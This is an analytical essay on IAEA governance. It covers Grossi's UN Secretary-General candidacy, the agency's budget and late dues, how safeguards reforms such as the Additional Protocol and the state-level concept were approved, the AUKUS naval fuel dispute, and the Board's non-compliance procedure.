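The Ferapontov appointment turned this into a specific accusation. Lippold (2026) argues in *Have Our International Organizations Lost Their Minds?*, an essay on a personal newsletter, that a candidate who needed Russia not to veto him had given Russia a post that it regards as its own. Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain, and a Russian had already run the same department, which handles nuclear energy, not inspections, since 2015.

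Grossi told the BBC that choosing a person for a post did not mean endorsing a government's policy or rewarding the country. He added that the previous Russian in the post had caused no public outcry, according to Kommersant's *Гросси ответил на критику после назначения россиянина на пост замглавы в МАГАТЭ* (2026). But Greenpeace had called for the man's suspension in 2022. Grossi suspended him in September 2026, but over a book he had published under a pseudonym, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities.

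Grossi has also promised to stay independent if he becomes Secretary-General, as Lenta.ru's *Гросси высказался о назначении на пост генсека ООН* (2026) reports. Vetogate's *مدير الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية يعتزم الترشح لمنصب الأمين العام للأمم المتحدة* (2026) quotes him as saying at a press conference in Vienna in June that a Secretary-General should solve problems and not act as a "secular pope" or a judge. He may well believe this, but a candidate who wanted to offend none of the five permanent members would say the same. Neither statement addresses the conflict of interest in running while in office, which exists even if every decision he has made was honest.

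The Council tests candidates in secret straw polls, whose results usually leak. Grossi led none of the polls for which full results are known. In the sixth, on 16 October, two permanent members opposed him, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Macky Sall se retira de la carrera por la ONU* (2026). Two weeks later he came second to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, with nine votes for and four against (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). He was second again on 20 November. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he fell to seven votes for and eight against, three of them from permanent members (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

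If Grossi did hope to win votes with the Ferapontov appointment, it doesn't seem to have worked. But the ballots don't identify countries, so Russia may have voted for him while others withdrew their support.

Ecuador's María Fernanda Espinosa withdrew the day after the tenth poll, leaving seven candidates (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on anyone. The UN analyst Richard Gowan told ABC News that most diplomats were concentrating on Grynspan and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, though he thought the deadlock might bring in new candidates. If Grossi loses, he can still seek a third term as IAEA Director General.

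## How the budget is agreed and paid

The Director General can't set the IAEA's budget, though he can negotiate with Iran without asking the Board. Governments agree on the budget each year, and some of them pay their share late.

### From draft to approval

The agency plans its work in two-year cycles, but governments approve the money each year. The Secretariat drafts a programme and budget for both years, and later a shorter update for the second. The Board's Programme and Budget Committee discusses the draft in early May. The Board then negotiates a figure to recommend to the General Conference, which decides in September. If either body votes, the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

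The Board's custom of never voting on the budget makes sense because Western governments and developing countries each hold more than a third of the seats, so a vote would probably only confirm that they disagreed. Instead, they bargain until nobody objects. This tends to favour whoever wants to spend least, because the others would rather accept a small budget than have none. For 2026, the Secretariat proposed an increase to cover rising prices, but member states agreed to keep the total unchanged, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

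### Where the money goes

The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €6.0 million is for buildings and major equipment. The other €436.1 million covers running costs, and 74 per cent of that goes on staff. The Secretariat also lists work it would like to do but cannot fund from the regular budget, and hopes donors will pay for it. Technical cooperation, which provides training, equipment and expert advice, mainly to developing countries, has separate funding, nearly all of it voluntary.

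| 2026, € million | Regular budget | Wanted from donors | Technical cooperation projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and other verification | 171.4 | 40.2 | 0 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Health, farming, water and environment | 48.5 | 23.8 | 75.0 |
| Nuclear power and science | 47.7 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
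| **Total running costs** | **436.1** | **159.4** | **129.1** |

Safeguards take 39 per cent of the regular running costs, far more than any other programme. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards took "most" of the regular budget and left technical cooperation dependent on voluntary money. The claim about safeguards is exaggerated, although their share rises to almost exactly half if administration is excluded. The claim about technical cooperation is largely right, because the regular budget pays for the staff who manage it but contributes very little towards the projects.

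### Who pays how much

Each member's bill starts from the United Nations' budget scale, which depends mainly on national income. The UN charges the United States 22 per cent, the highest rate any member pays, but the IAEA charges it a base rate of 25 per cent. For every other member except the very smallest payers, the IAEA multiplies the UN rate by about 0.962, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025).

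The UN rates below for the United States, China and Japan come from Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), and Germany's comes from the United Nations' *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses*. The last two columns follow from these rates and the €439.0 million that the agency bills its members.

| Member | UN rate | IAEA base rate | Approximate bill for 2026 |
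|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 25% | €110 million |
| China | 20% | 19.2% | €84 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | 6.6% | €29 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.5% | €24 million |

China's share of the UN budget rose from about 3 per cent in 2010 to about 15.3 per cent under the scale for 2022–24. The UN's food agency was still using that rate a year later, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025). The current scale raised China's share by nearly a third. The IAEA applies each UN scale a year late, so the increase took effect there only in 2026. China now owes almost three times as much as Japan.

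### The shield for poorer members

In the 1970s the NPT brought many more countries under inspection, and developing countries didn't want to pay for a system they thought mainly served other countries' interests. The Conference therefore gave them partial relief from safeguards costs, an arrangement known as **shielding**, and richer members made up the difference.

To calculate each member's contribution, the Secretariat splits the assessed budget into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. All members pay their base rate on the non-safeguards part. For safeguards, 122 "shielded" members pay what the phase-out rules require, 26 others pay their base rate, and the remaining 32 pay slightly more than their base rate to cover the rest.

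The shield is now nearly gone. The Conference began phasing it out in 2006, over periods of 7 to 25 years for four categories of members. Three categories already pay in full, and the fourth pays 88 per cent and should reach 100 per cent around 2032. A member in the fourth category with a base rate of 0.1 per cent pays about €267,000 towards the general part and €152,000 towards safeguards, a total of €418,000. Without the shield it would pay €439,000, so it saves less than 5 per cent of its bill.

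The change in incentives matters more than this small saving. When richer members paid most of any increase in the cost of inspections, poorer members had little financial reason to resist it. Poorer members now pay close to their full share of every increase.

### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

The largest Western contributors to international organisations have coordinated their positions on budgets through the Geneva Group since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began to insist on **zero real growth**, which lets a budget rise no faster than inflation. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by John Carlson and John Tilemann, calls the policy a blunt instrument that governments applied to every agency regardless of its importance. Tilemann was chief of staff to two Directors General, so he isn't neutral, but he knows what the policy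 did to the agency.

The main exception came in 2003, when the United States supported a real increase of about a tenth, spread over several years. It wanted stronger inspections after the attacks of September 2001 and the discovery of Iran's secret enrichment work, and most of the new money went to safeguards. The Board also agreed to revise the 2023 budget upwards, but only to offset part of that period's high inflation.

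The 2025 budget still followed zero real growth. For 2026 and 2027, governments moved to **zero nominal growth**, meaning the same number of euros each year whatever happens to prices. The usual formula would have raised the budget by 3.8 per cent a year, with about 2 points for expected inflation and 1.8 points as a correction, presumably for earlier years when prices had risen faster than forecast.

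Dropping one such increase costs the agency €16.8 million in 2026. Dropping the second as well brings the 2027 loss to €34.2 million, because the first is still missing. The two losses add up to the €51 million reduction that the IAEA reports. The Secretariat found savings of €4.4 million over the same two years, less than a tenth of that reduction.

The agency's workload is growing for reasons it doesn't control. Twenty countries have joined in the past ten years, and inspectors are responsible for a record amount of nuclear material. The argument for a tight budget is that organisations rarely look for savings unless they have to. But governments froze almost every programme at its 2025 level instead of deciding which work should shrink, and so avoided an argument about priorities.

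In May 2026 the committee considered a draft update that kept the 2027 budget at the same €442.1 million. The European Union warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that repeated freezes were cuts in real terms and "will not be sustainable over time", but accepted the draft "in the spirit of consensus". The Group of 77 (2026) took note of the draft and insisted that it set no precedent against adjusting future budgets for inflation. Governments had made much the same compromise the year before.

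### What donors pay for

Voluntary contributions supplied 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025, or roughly €246 million. They come in several forms:

- The **Technical Cooperation Fund** has a target that governments agree in advance, €98 million for 2027. Each member knows what share it should give, but no member has to give it.
- The **Nuclear Security Fund** pays for work such as protecting nuclear material from theft. The regular budget gave nuclear security €7.3 million for 2026, and the Secretariat hoped to get another €43.0 million from donors. Donors would therefore pay for about 85 per cent of the programme.
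- **Earmarked gifts** go to a project or activity that the donor has chosen. They can pay for almost anything, including laboratory equipment and inspections.

Donors can influence what the agency does through their choice of what to fund, without giving the Director General orders. The Secretariat has a list of things it would like to do, and donors pay for the ones they care about. Technical cooperation has a similar list of projects that the Board has approved on their merits but that have no money until a donor funds them. Donors can also propose something new, as they did with the nuclear fuel bank. The Board still had to approve it, but governments could have ignored the plan much more easily if $150 million had not already been pledged.

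Carlson and Tilemann describe how some governments hold the regular budget, over which every member has a say, to zero growth and then pay separately for the programmes they consider vital. The United States has long been a major donor of this kind, and China has become a significant one. The US budget office set aside $95 million for the agency in a non-proliferation account separate from US dues, according to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*. That is nearly as much as the United States owes in dues for a year, and Washington has much more choice over how the agency uses it.

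Voluntary money has let the agency do more than its members would have agreed to fund together, but a donor can stop giving whenever it likes. Voluntary contributions fell by 5.1 per cent in 2025, which accounts for most of the drop in the agency's total revenue from €724.1 million to €708.2 million. The Group of 77 warns that relying too much on such money could damage the agency's independence.

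Each of the two main groups of governments favours a programme that depends on voluntary contributions. The European Union complains that nuclear security is "overly reliant" on them, and developing countries have spent years asking for technical cooperation funds that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". Each group wants more reliable funding for its own programme but doesn't want to give up much for the other's.

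The Group of 77 wants the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund to move "in tandem" with the regular budget, including adjustments for inflation. Western governments that want more money for inspectors therefore have to promise more for cancer treatment and crop research too. In the package behind the 2003 increase, developing countries accepted a larger safeguards budget and the end of the shield, and the fund's target went up.

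The link has a weakness for developing countries, because it works in both directions. A 3.8 per cent adjustment would have added about €3.7 million to a €98 million target, but when governments freeze the regular budget, they have an excuse to hold the target down as well. Members must also pay for safeguards spending, while they are only asked to contribute to the fund.

### Running out of cash

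Even after its budget is approved, the agency needs contributions to arrive on time so that it can pay salaries. Dues are payable in January, or thirty days after the Director General asks for them if that is later. The United States usually pays its dues to international organisations late in the year because its financial year begins in October, and this has occasionally left the agency short of money. In September 2023 Grossi said he didn't know whether he could pay salaries in a month's time, and that the only similar situation had been in 1995, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Enough governments then paid to keep the agency's finances sound throughout 2024.

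The problem returned in 2025. In November Grossi told the Board that late payments had caused a serious shortage of cash. The EU replied that all its members had paid in full for 2025 and earlier years (European Union, *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business*, 2025).

The situation had worsened by June 2026, when Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Grossi also warned that without significant payments the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations, which include inspections. Some money must have arrived, because the agency was still operating when the Conference met in September, but Carlson and Tilemann still described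 a financial crisis that month.

They name the United States and China, which together owe about 45 per cent of the budget, and call their late payment "bullying behaviour". This may be unfair to China. By the end of October 2025, it had paid the UN's food agency everything it owed, while the United States still owed money for that year and earlier ones. If China behaves similarly at the IAEA, it eventually pays what it owes.

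The American delays look more deliberate. The Trump administration has delayed or halted payments to several UN bodies. In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) pointed out that the State Department had identified the two agencies concerned as directly advancing US national security. One of them is evidently the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria.

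The IAEA is vulnerable when large contributors pay late. Its running costs of €436.1 million a year come to about €8.4 million a week. If the United States paid its €110 million contribution a year late and everyone else paid on time, the agency would be short of about 13 weeks of spending and would run out of money around the end of September. If China were a year late too, the gap would grow to 23 weeks. Cancelling all travel and dismissing every consultant for the year would save less than three weeks of spending, because most of the budget is salaries.

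The Secretariat has announced correspondingly modest savings. It has reduced staff benefits, held down the cost of health insurance for retired staff, and sent fewer people on fewer and shorter trips. Nobody has reported that it cancelled inspections for lack of money.

The main remedy under discussion is a larger Working Capital Fund, the reserve that the agency draws on while it waits for dues. The Secretariat has proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports the increase and expects to discuss the details in 2027. A fund of that size would cover about a month of regular-budget spending, which is enough for an ordinary delay but not for a year without US dues. Members also pay for the fund through assessed advances, so the governments that cause the shortage would owe a large part of the reserve meant to cover it.

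Members have a reason to pay eventually, because under the Statute they lose their vote once their arrears reach two years' dues, according to the IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025). But the largest payer can still fall more than a year behind and keep its vote on the Board. A government can also withhold money openly to make a political point, as the United States did in 1982.

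## How new inspection methods are approved

The agency has a limited budget for inspections and legal limits on where its inspectors can go. Each safeguards agreement is a treaty, so the Board can't give a state new duties by vote. The Board can decide how the agency uses its existing rights, or it can approve a new text that governments may accept or refuse. Ever since inspectors found out what Iraq had hidden from them, governments have argued over whether a new method falls under existing rights or requires a new text.

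### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider rights than Iraq's safeguards agreement did. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with three declared facilities. Iraq had separated plutonium and worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there, where inspectors had no routine access.

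Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but gaps in the agreement also helped it, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy. Iraq didn't have to report making magnets or centrifuge parts, because these contain no nuclear material. It also didn't have to tell the agency it was building an enrichment plant until 180 days before any uranium arrived.

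Hans Blix, then Director General, sent the Board his first proposals in November 1991. He wanted the Board to confirm that the agency could carry out special inspections at places a state had not declared. He also planned a small unit to assess information from outside the safeguards system, including intelligence from member governments.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but expected them only "on rare occasions". Germany and Belgium complained that the Board had not mentioned intelligence in its decision, and Germany's governor insisted that Blix could use all information "regardless of its source". France read the text in much the same way, but the Board as a whole had not said so. The Secretariat used intelligence anyway, and in 1993 it showed the Board American satellite photographs of North Korea. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the governors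 were "stunned to silence".

The Board also asked states to tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt had wondered what information would be relevant so early, and India thought the information would be unimportant and expensive to collect. The Board settled on a series of reports that become more detailed as the project advances. To make this binding, each state had to change a technical annex to its agreement. Iran agreed to do so only in 2003 and stopped applying the change in 2007.

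In 1993 the Board endorsed a scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment, but it was weaker than the one Blix had originally wanted. He had wanted reports of production and imports too, with inspectors checking that the equipment had arrived. The endorsed version was voluntary and covered only exports, without routine checks. Developing countries also objected to the list of items, which came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. The United States wanted changes to that list to take effect automatically unless someone objected. The Group of 77 insisted that the Board approve each change, and it got its way.

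### The two parts of 93+2

In December 1993 the Secretariat began a programme to test more ambitious methods. It was due to finish in two years, so it became known as "93+2". The most promising method was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. The Secretariat organised trials in twelve countries.

The legal argument was harder to settle. In March 1995 the Board agreed that inspectors should verify both the "correctness and completeness" of what a state declares. One could argue that if the agency must check completeness, it must also have the access it needs to do so. Spain suggested that the Board or the General Conference could issue an interpretation of the existing agreements. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. The Secretariat was also cautious, because the agency could not on its own reinterpret a treaty with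 a state.

In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals in two. Part 1 contained methods it thought existing agreements allowed, such as taking samples at places inspectors could already enter, monitoring equipment remotely, and studying satellite images and published information. In June the Board took note of the plan and urged states to cooperate. Part 2 contained proposals that needed new consent, including wider declarations and access to more places.

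Asking for new consent was politically safer but had a lasting drawback. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the history's second volume, conclude that the mere existence of a separate protocol suggests that the agency lacks the protocol's powers in states that have not accepted it. The Spanish approach might have avoided this, but a state that rejected the interpretation could have refused access and claimed to be obeying its treaty, which would have left the agency arguing about law with the states it most wanted to inspect.

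### Bargaining over the Additional Protocol

Part 2 became the Model Additional Protocol. The United States thought the Board could approve the Secretariat's draft in June 1996, after five years of discussion. But most governments wanted to negotiate the text, so the Board set up a committee, known as Committee 24, that IAEA members not on the Board could also join. It met from July 1996 to April 1997.

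Much of the resistance came from countries with large civilian nuclear industries. Brazil said that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might now face inspection. Belgium, Japan and Germany also worried about the burden on their firms, and several governments doubted that their constitutions let them open private property to foreign inspectors. The history cites the German researcher Oliver Meier, who found that Germany stalled at first and changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

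The main dispute was over when inspectors could ask for access. Japan, Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted to allow it only to resolve a question or inconsistency in a state's declarations. Australia, Sweden, Greece and others replied that this would defeat the purpose, since Iraq's declarations had looked consistent. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States warned that an agency confined to declared sites would be "fighting the last war".

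Germany proposed most of the eventual compromise. On nuclear sites and at other places where a state has declared nuclear material, inspectors may visit selected locations to check that nothing is hidden there. Elsewhere, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before they can visit. They may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". For private property, a state often only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide access. It can also ask for "managed" access, which lets it protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still do their job.

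The agency gave up a lot to get this. An early draft included a request for information about military and industrial sites near nuclear facilities, but the Secretariat dropped it in 1995. The United States wanted reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, but the final lists left it out. States must report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, but the agency doesn't routinely verify them.

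Countries without nuclear weapons also wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to accept some of the new measures. Under the NPT the five didn't have to accept inspections at all, and Germany and Japan did not want their companies to bear burdens that American or French competitors escaped. On 15 May 1997, just before the Board approved the text, the five told it which measures they would accept. The United States accepted everything except where national security was involved. Britain and France accepted measures connected with activities in non-nuclear-weapon states, including some access for inspectors. Russia and China made similar offers without access for inspectors. Rosenthal and colleagues think there would have been no consensus without these promises.

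In *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew (2023) gives three reasons for the success: the shock of Iraq and North Korea, constant consultation, and a committee that mostly kept to technical and legal points. The shock probably mattered most. Iraq, whose conduct had prompted the negotiations, had just lost a war and couldn't influence them, so no powerful group of governments was defending it.

The protocol was still voluntary. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted one. Today more than 140 states have one in force, including the five nuclear-weapon states and India, according to the IAEA. But the states that stayed out in 2009 included six NPT members with more than one nuclear facility: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since accepted a protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reported that Brazil and some of its neighbours were reluctant to take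 on further commitments while the nuclear powers were making so little progress on disarmament.

### One success and one failure in 2005

The next changes concerned states with little or no nuclear material. Since 1974 these states had been able to sign a **small quantities protocol**, which suspended most of their reporting duties and all inspections. They didn't even have to submit an initial report on their nuclear material, so the agency couldn't check whether they qualified (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022, *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*).

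ElBaradei reported the problem to the Board in May 2005. In June the Board agreed that the protocols were a weakness, and in early September the Secretariat held a seminar to answer members' questions. On 20 September the Board kept the protocols but changed their standard text and tightened the conditions for getting one, according to the IAEA. The new text restores the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. A state planning a nuclear facility no longer qualifies for a protocol.

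The Board could stop approving the old text at once, but 76 states already had protocols in force, and each had to agree to change its own. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 15 states still had the old version in 2024, nineteen years later, and that the agency could draw no conclusion about their nuclear material. The Board had approved an old-style protocol for Saudi Arabia in June 2005, the same month it called such protocols a weakness. Saudi Arabia kept the protocol until the end of 2024, by which time its first research reactor was close to completion.

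A more ambitious effort began in June 2005 and failed. President George W. Bush had proposed a special committee of the Board to strengthen inspections and compliance, and he wanted to exclude states under investigation. Other governments suspected that the real target was Iran. A non-aligned diplomat told AFP that the Board created the committee only after members had "completely overhauled" the American proposal, according to Dawn's *IAEA sets up body to handle N plans*. The committee was advisory, had a two-year mandate and was open to every Board member.

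The committee's purpose was also unclear. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* asked how its work would differ from that of the expert group that had advised Directors General on inspections since 1975. A year after the committee was created, ElBaradei could say only that it "has begun considering" improvements (Arms Control Association 2006). The Secretariat gave it a list of recommendations, but the committee had agreed on none of them when its mandate ran out in 2007.

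The small quantities problem was specific, the Secretariat had a remedy ready, and no major dispute depended on it. The committee started with a broad aim and no draft text, while the Board was deeply divided over Iran. The same governments took part in both efforts, so a general dislike of stronger inspections can't explain the different outcomes.

### What the state-level concept changes

Traditionally, the agency planned inspections facility by facility. The type of plant and the amount of material in it largely determined how often inspectors came. This was predictable, but it concentrated effort in countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan, simply because they had the most facilities.

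By 2002 the agency had begun to relax some routine inspections in states with an Additional Protocol where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The Board took note of these "integrated safeguards" that year with little discussion. Mayhew attributes this to close consultation, the hope of saving money and momentum from 1997.

The Secretariat then wanted to plan inspections in every country by looking at the state as a whole. This is the **state-level concept**, and it works roughly as follows:

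1. Analysts work out the technically plausible ways in which the state could obtain material for a bomb. It might divert declared material, for example, or build a secret enrichment plant.
2. They estimate how quickly the state could complete each of these, and decide what inspectors would need to detect along the way.
3. They choose inspections and other measures to meet those objectives, and put them in an annual plan.
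4. They compare the results with everything else the agency knows about the state, then draw a conclusion and revise the plan.

Suppose a country has several power reactors but no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The fuel is of little use for a bomb until the country builds one. Under the state-level concept, inspectors could visit the reactors less often and spend more time looking for signs of a hidden extraction plant. The agency's outside advisers had suggested much the same change in priorities in 1993. But two countries with identical reactors could now receive different numbers of inspections because of other things the agency believed about them.

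### Russia's objections and how the Board closed the matter

Russia began to question the concept in the Board in 2012, the year after it criticised Amano's annex on Iran's suspected weapons work. Governments wondered whether the Iran investigation was a trial run for methods the agency would later use everywhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). The Secretariat also confused them by changing its terminology from "integrated" to "information-driven" to "state-level" safeguards.

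Russia objected because it feared that a few governments could direct inspectors at their opponents by supplying selected intelligence, and that judgements about a whole state would favour those governments' friends. The Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov told an IAEA symposium in October 2014 that safeguards must not become a means of rewarding states for "their political loyalty". He also rejected the idea that carrying out safeguards was the Secretariat's business alone.

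The General Conference had asked the Secretariat in September 2012 to explain the concept to the Board. The resulting report, which the Board discussed in September 2013, made things worse. Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls the response "decidedly vitriolic" and complains that some states used the occasion to question older reforms. As a senior IAEA lawyer, she had helped draft the Additional Protocol, so she had reason to defend those reforms, but the reaction was certainly much stronger than in 2002.

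The Secretariat held about a year of consultations and produced a longer document, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014). It limited the characteristics that could affect a state's inspection plan to six:

- the state's safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear facilities and related technical abilities
- the competence of its own nuclear accounting authority
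- the agency's ability to use particular methods there
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the state

Amano and his staff also assured the Board that the concept would create no new rights or duties and would apply to each state only within its own agreement. They said the agency would not use it to get Additional Protocol access from a state that had no protocol. The agency would consult states when developing plans for them, and would use information about them only for safeguards.

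According to a later United Nations debate, the Board took note of the document in September 2014. It neither approved the concept nor stopped it. At the General Conference a week later, Brazil still wanted the safeguards resolution to include a new paragraph on the agency's duty to respect each state's agreement, and Algeria supported it, according to the IAEA. The resolution recorded Amano's assurances. The Secretariat went ahead and has since drawn up state-level plans for well over a hundred states, while Russia has continued to object. Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had increasingly disagreed about nuclear verification for about a decade.

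### Was Russia right?

Russia had identified a real weakness in the use of intelligence. The Niger documents were forgeries, and ElBaradei could show this only because he had been able to examine them. Even accurate intelligence can mislead if it all comes from governments with the same enemies, because inspectors then learn a lot about some countries and very little about others. The six factors don't solve this problem. But an agency that refused intelligence would have missed several of Iraq's hidden sites and the suspected waste stores in North Korea. Russia's argument is a reason to check intelligence carefully, and perhaps to tell an accused state more about the evidence, but not to ban intelligence.

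Russia's complaint about discretion is weaker. Treating every reactor alike gives a cooperative country with thirty reactors far more attention than a secretive country with one, and correcting this requires judgement. Russia could reasonably ask for a published list of factors, and the 2014 document provided one. But one factor, "cooperation", is still partly a matter of opinion, and the Secretariat assesses it without any independent check.

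Russia was legally right that the Board can supervise how the Secretariat carries out safeguards. But if the Board examined each country's plan, governments under inspection could learn where inspectors would look, and votes on the plans would bring in the political pressure that Russia said it wanted to keep out. Russia had little at stake as an inspected state, because as a nuclear-weapon state it chooses which of its facilities to offer for inspection. Concern for allies such as Iran and Syria probably influenced its position at least as much as legal principle did.

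### Submarine fuel and the AUKUS dispute

Since 2021, China has led calls for members to have more say, over a case that does not involve intelligence. Under AUKUS, a security pact with the United Kingdom and the United States, Australia plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. American and British submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

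Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement allows a state to take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a non-weapons military use, such as propulsion. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency on how long the exemption lasts and what the state will report. No state has completed such an arrangement. In March 2023, Australia asked to begin negotiating one, according to the IAEA (2024). Brazil, which is building its own nuclear submarine, will need a similar arrangement.

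The agreement says that "the Agency" must consent, but doesn't specify whether that means the Secretariat or the Board. The UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) maintained that the Board had already authorised the Director General to act, presumably when it approved Australia's safeguards agreement. The three partners also accept that he will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action". They have not said whether the Board would vote on approving it or only take note of it. If the Board only takes note, it can't send the text back.

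China wants a process open to all member states before the text is finished. It argues that the NPT never foresaw a nuclear-weapon state giving tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, and that the terms would set a precedent for everyone. China and Russia both warn of a loophole, and InDepthNews suggests that South Korea and Japan might be next to want nuclear-powered submarines. China also has a strategic interest, since it is the country the submarines are most obviously meant to deter. An open committee working by consensus would let China delay them indefinitely.

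The partners reply that Article 14 exists because the drafters foresaw naval reactors. The fuel will arrive in welded units, and Australia has no plant that could process it for a weapon. The UK government added in *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) that "intergovernmental discussions" outside the usual channels would undermine every state's right to deal with the agency confidentially. Earlier that year it had complained that "one member state" kept trying to put AUKUS on the agenda as a separate item, as if Australia had broken a rule.

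Past practice gives each side something to cite.

| Change | How members took part | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Negotiated the text in an open committee | Approved a model text |
| Integrated safeguards, 2002 | Secretariat consulted them | Took note |
| Small quantities protocols, 2005 | Board debate and a seminar | Approved a new standard text |
| State-level concept, 2014 | A year of consultations | Took note |

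When the agency wrote a model for many states, its members had a chance to shape it. But the details of one state's inspections have normally been confidential between that state and the Secretariat. Though Australia's arrangement formally covers only one state, it is the first of its kind and will very likely serve as a model for Brazil and others. It would probably be best for members to agree on general principles for naval fuel, and to that extent China's demand is reasonable, whatever its motives. The Secretariat would still negotiate the classified and technical details with Australia.

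The negotiations were still going on in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). Grossi had sent the Board his fourth report on the programme in November 2025. The partners have little reason to bypass the Board, and the Australian mission denies that they intend to. Under their own agreement, no nuclear material can go to Australia until the arrangement is in place. In a vote on the 2026–27 Board, the sixteen Western states and close partners could outvote China even if every developing country abstained.

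## How the Board finds a state in breach, from North Korea to Iran

When inspectors discover that a state has hidden nuclear material, the Board has to decide whether to make a **non-compliance finding**, a formal decision that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. A finding needs only a simple majority, but the Board seldom makes one. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

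### The steps in Article XII.C

The Statute sets out the procedure in one paragraph, Article XII.C:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes their report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. If it has, the Board calls on the state to put things right "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

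If the state doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can go on to penalties.

The drafters wrote that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, so it must report once it has made a finding. But nothing in the article forces it to make the finding, and the drafters didn't define non-compliance. Inspectors regularly find late reports and accounting mistakes, and no government wants the Security Council to hear about each one, so somebody has to decide which failures are serious enough to count as non-compliance. Directors General have usually written about "failures" or "breaches" and left the term "non-compliance" to the Board.

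Article XII.C also sets no deadline for the report, so the Board can make a finding and report it in the same resolution, or report it months later. Separating the two steps makes a finding easier to support, because a government can agree that a state broke its agreement without yet sending the case to the Security Council. It also gives the state time to avoid the report by cooperating.

The Board has two other grounds for going to the Security Council. Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement allows the Board to report a state if the agency cannot rule out diversion. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence, which in practice means threats to peace and security.

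### Romania, North Korea and Libya

Romania's breach was the smallest. In 1992 its new government told the agency that scientists under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and invited inspectors to investigate. The agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 80,000 times that amount. The Board still reported the case to the Security Council, for information.

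North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 it refused the special inspection that Hans Blix had requested, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council in the same resolution, by 28 votes to 2 (China and Libya), with 4 abstentions. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, after it had expelled the inspectors, and this time nobody voted against.

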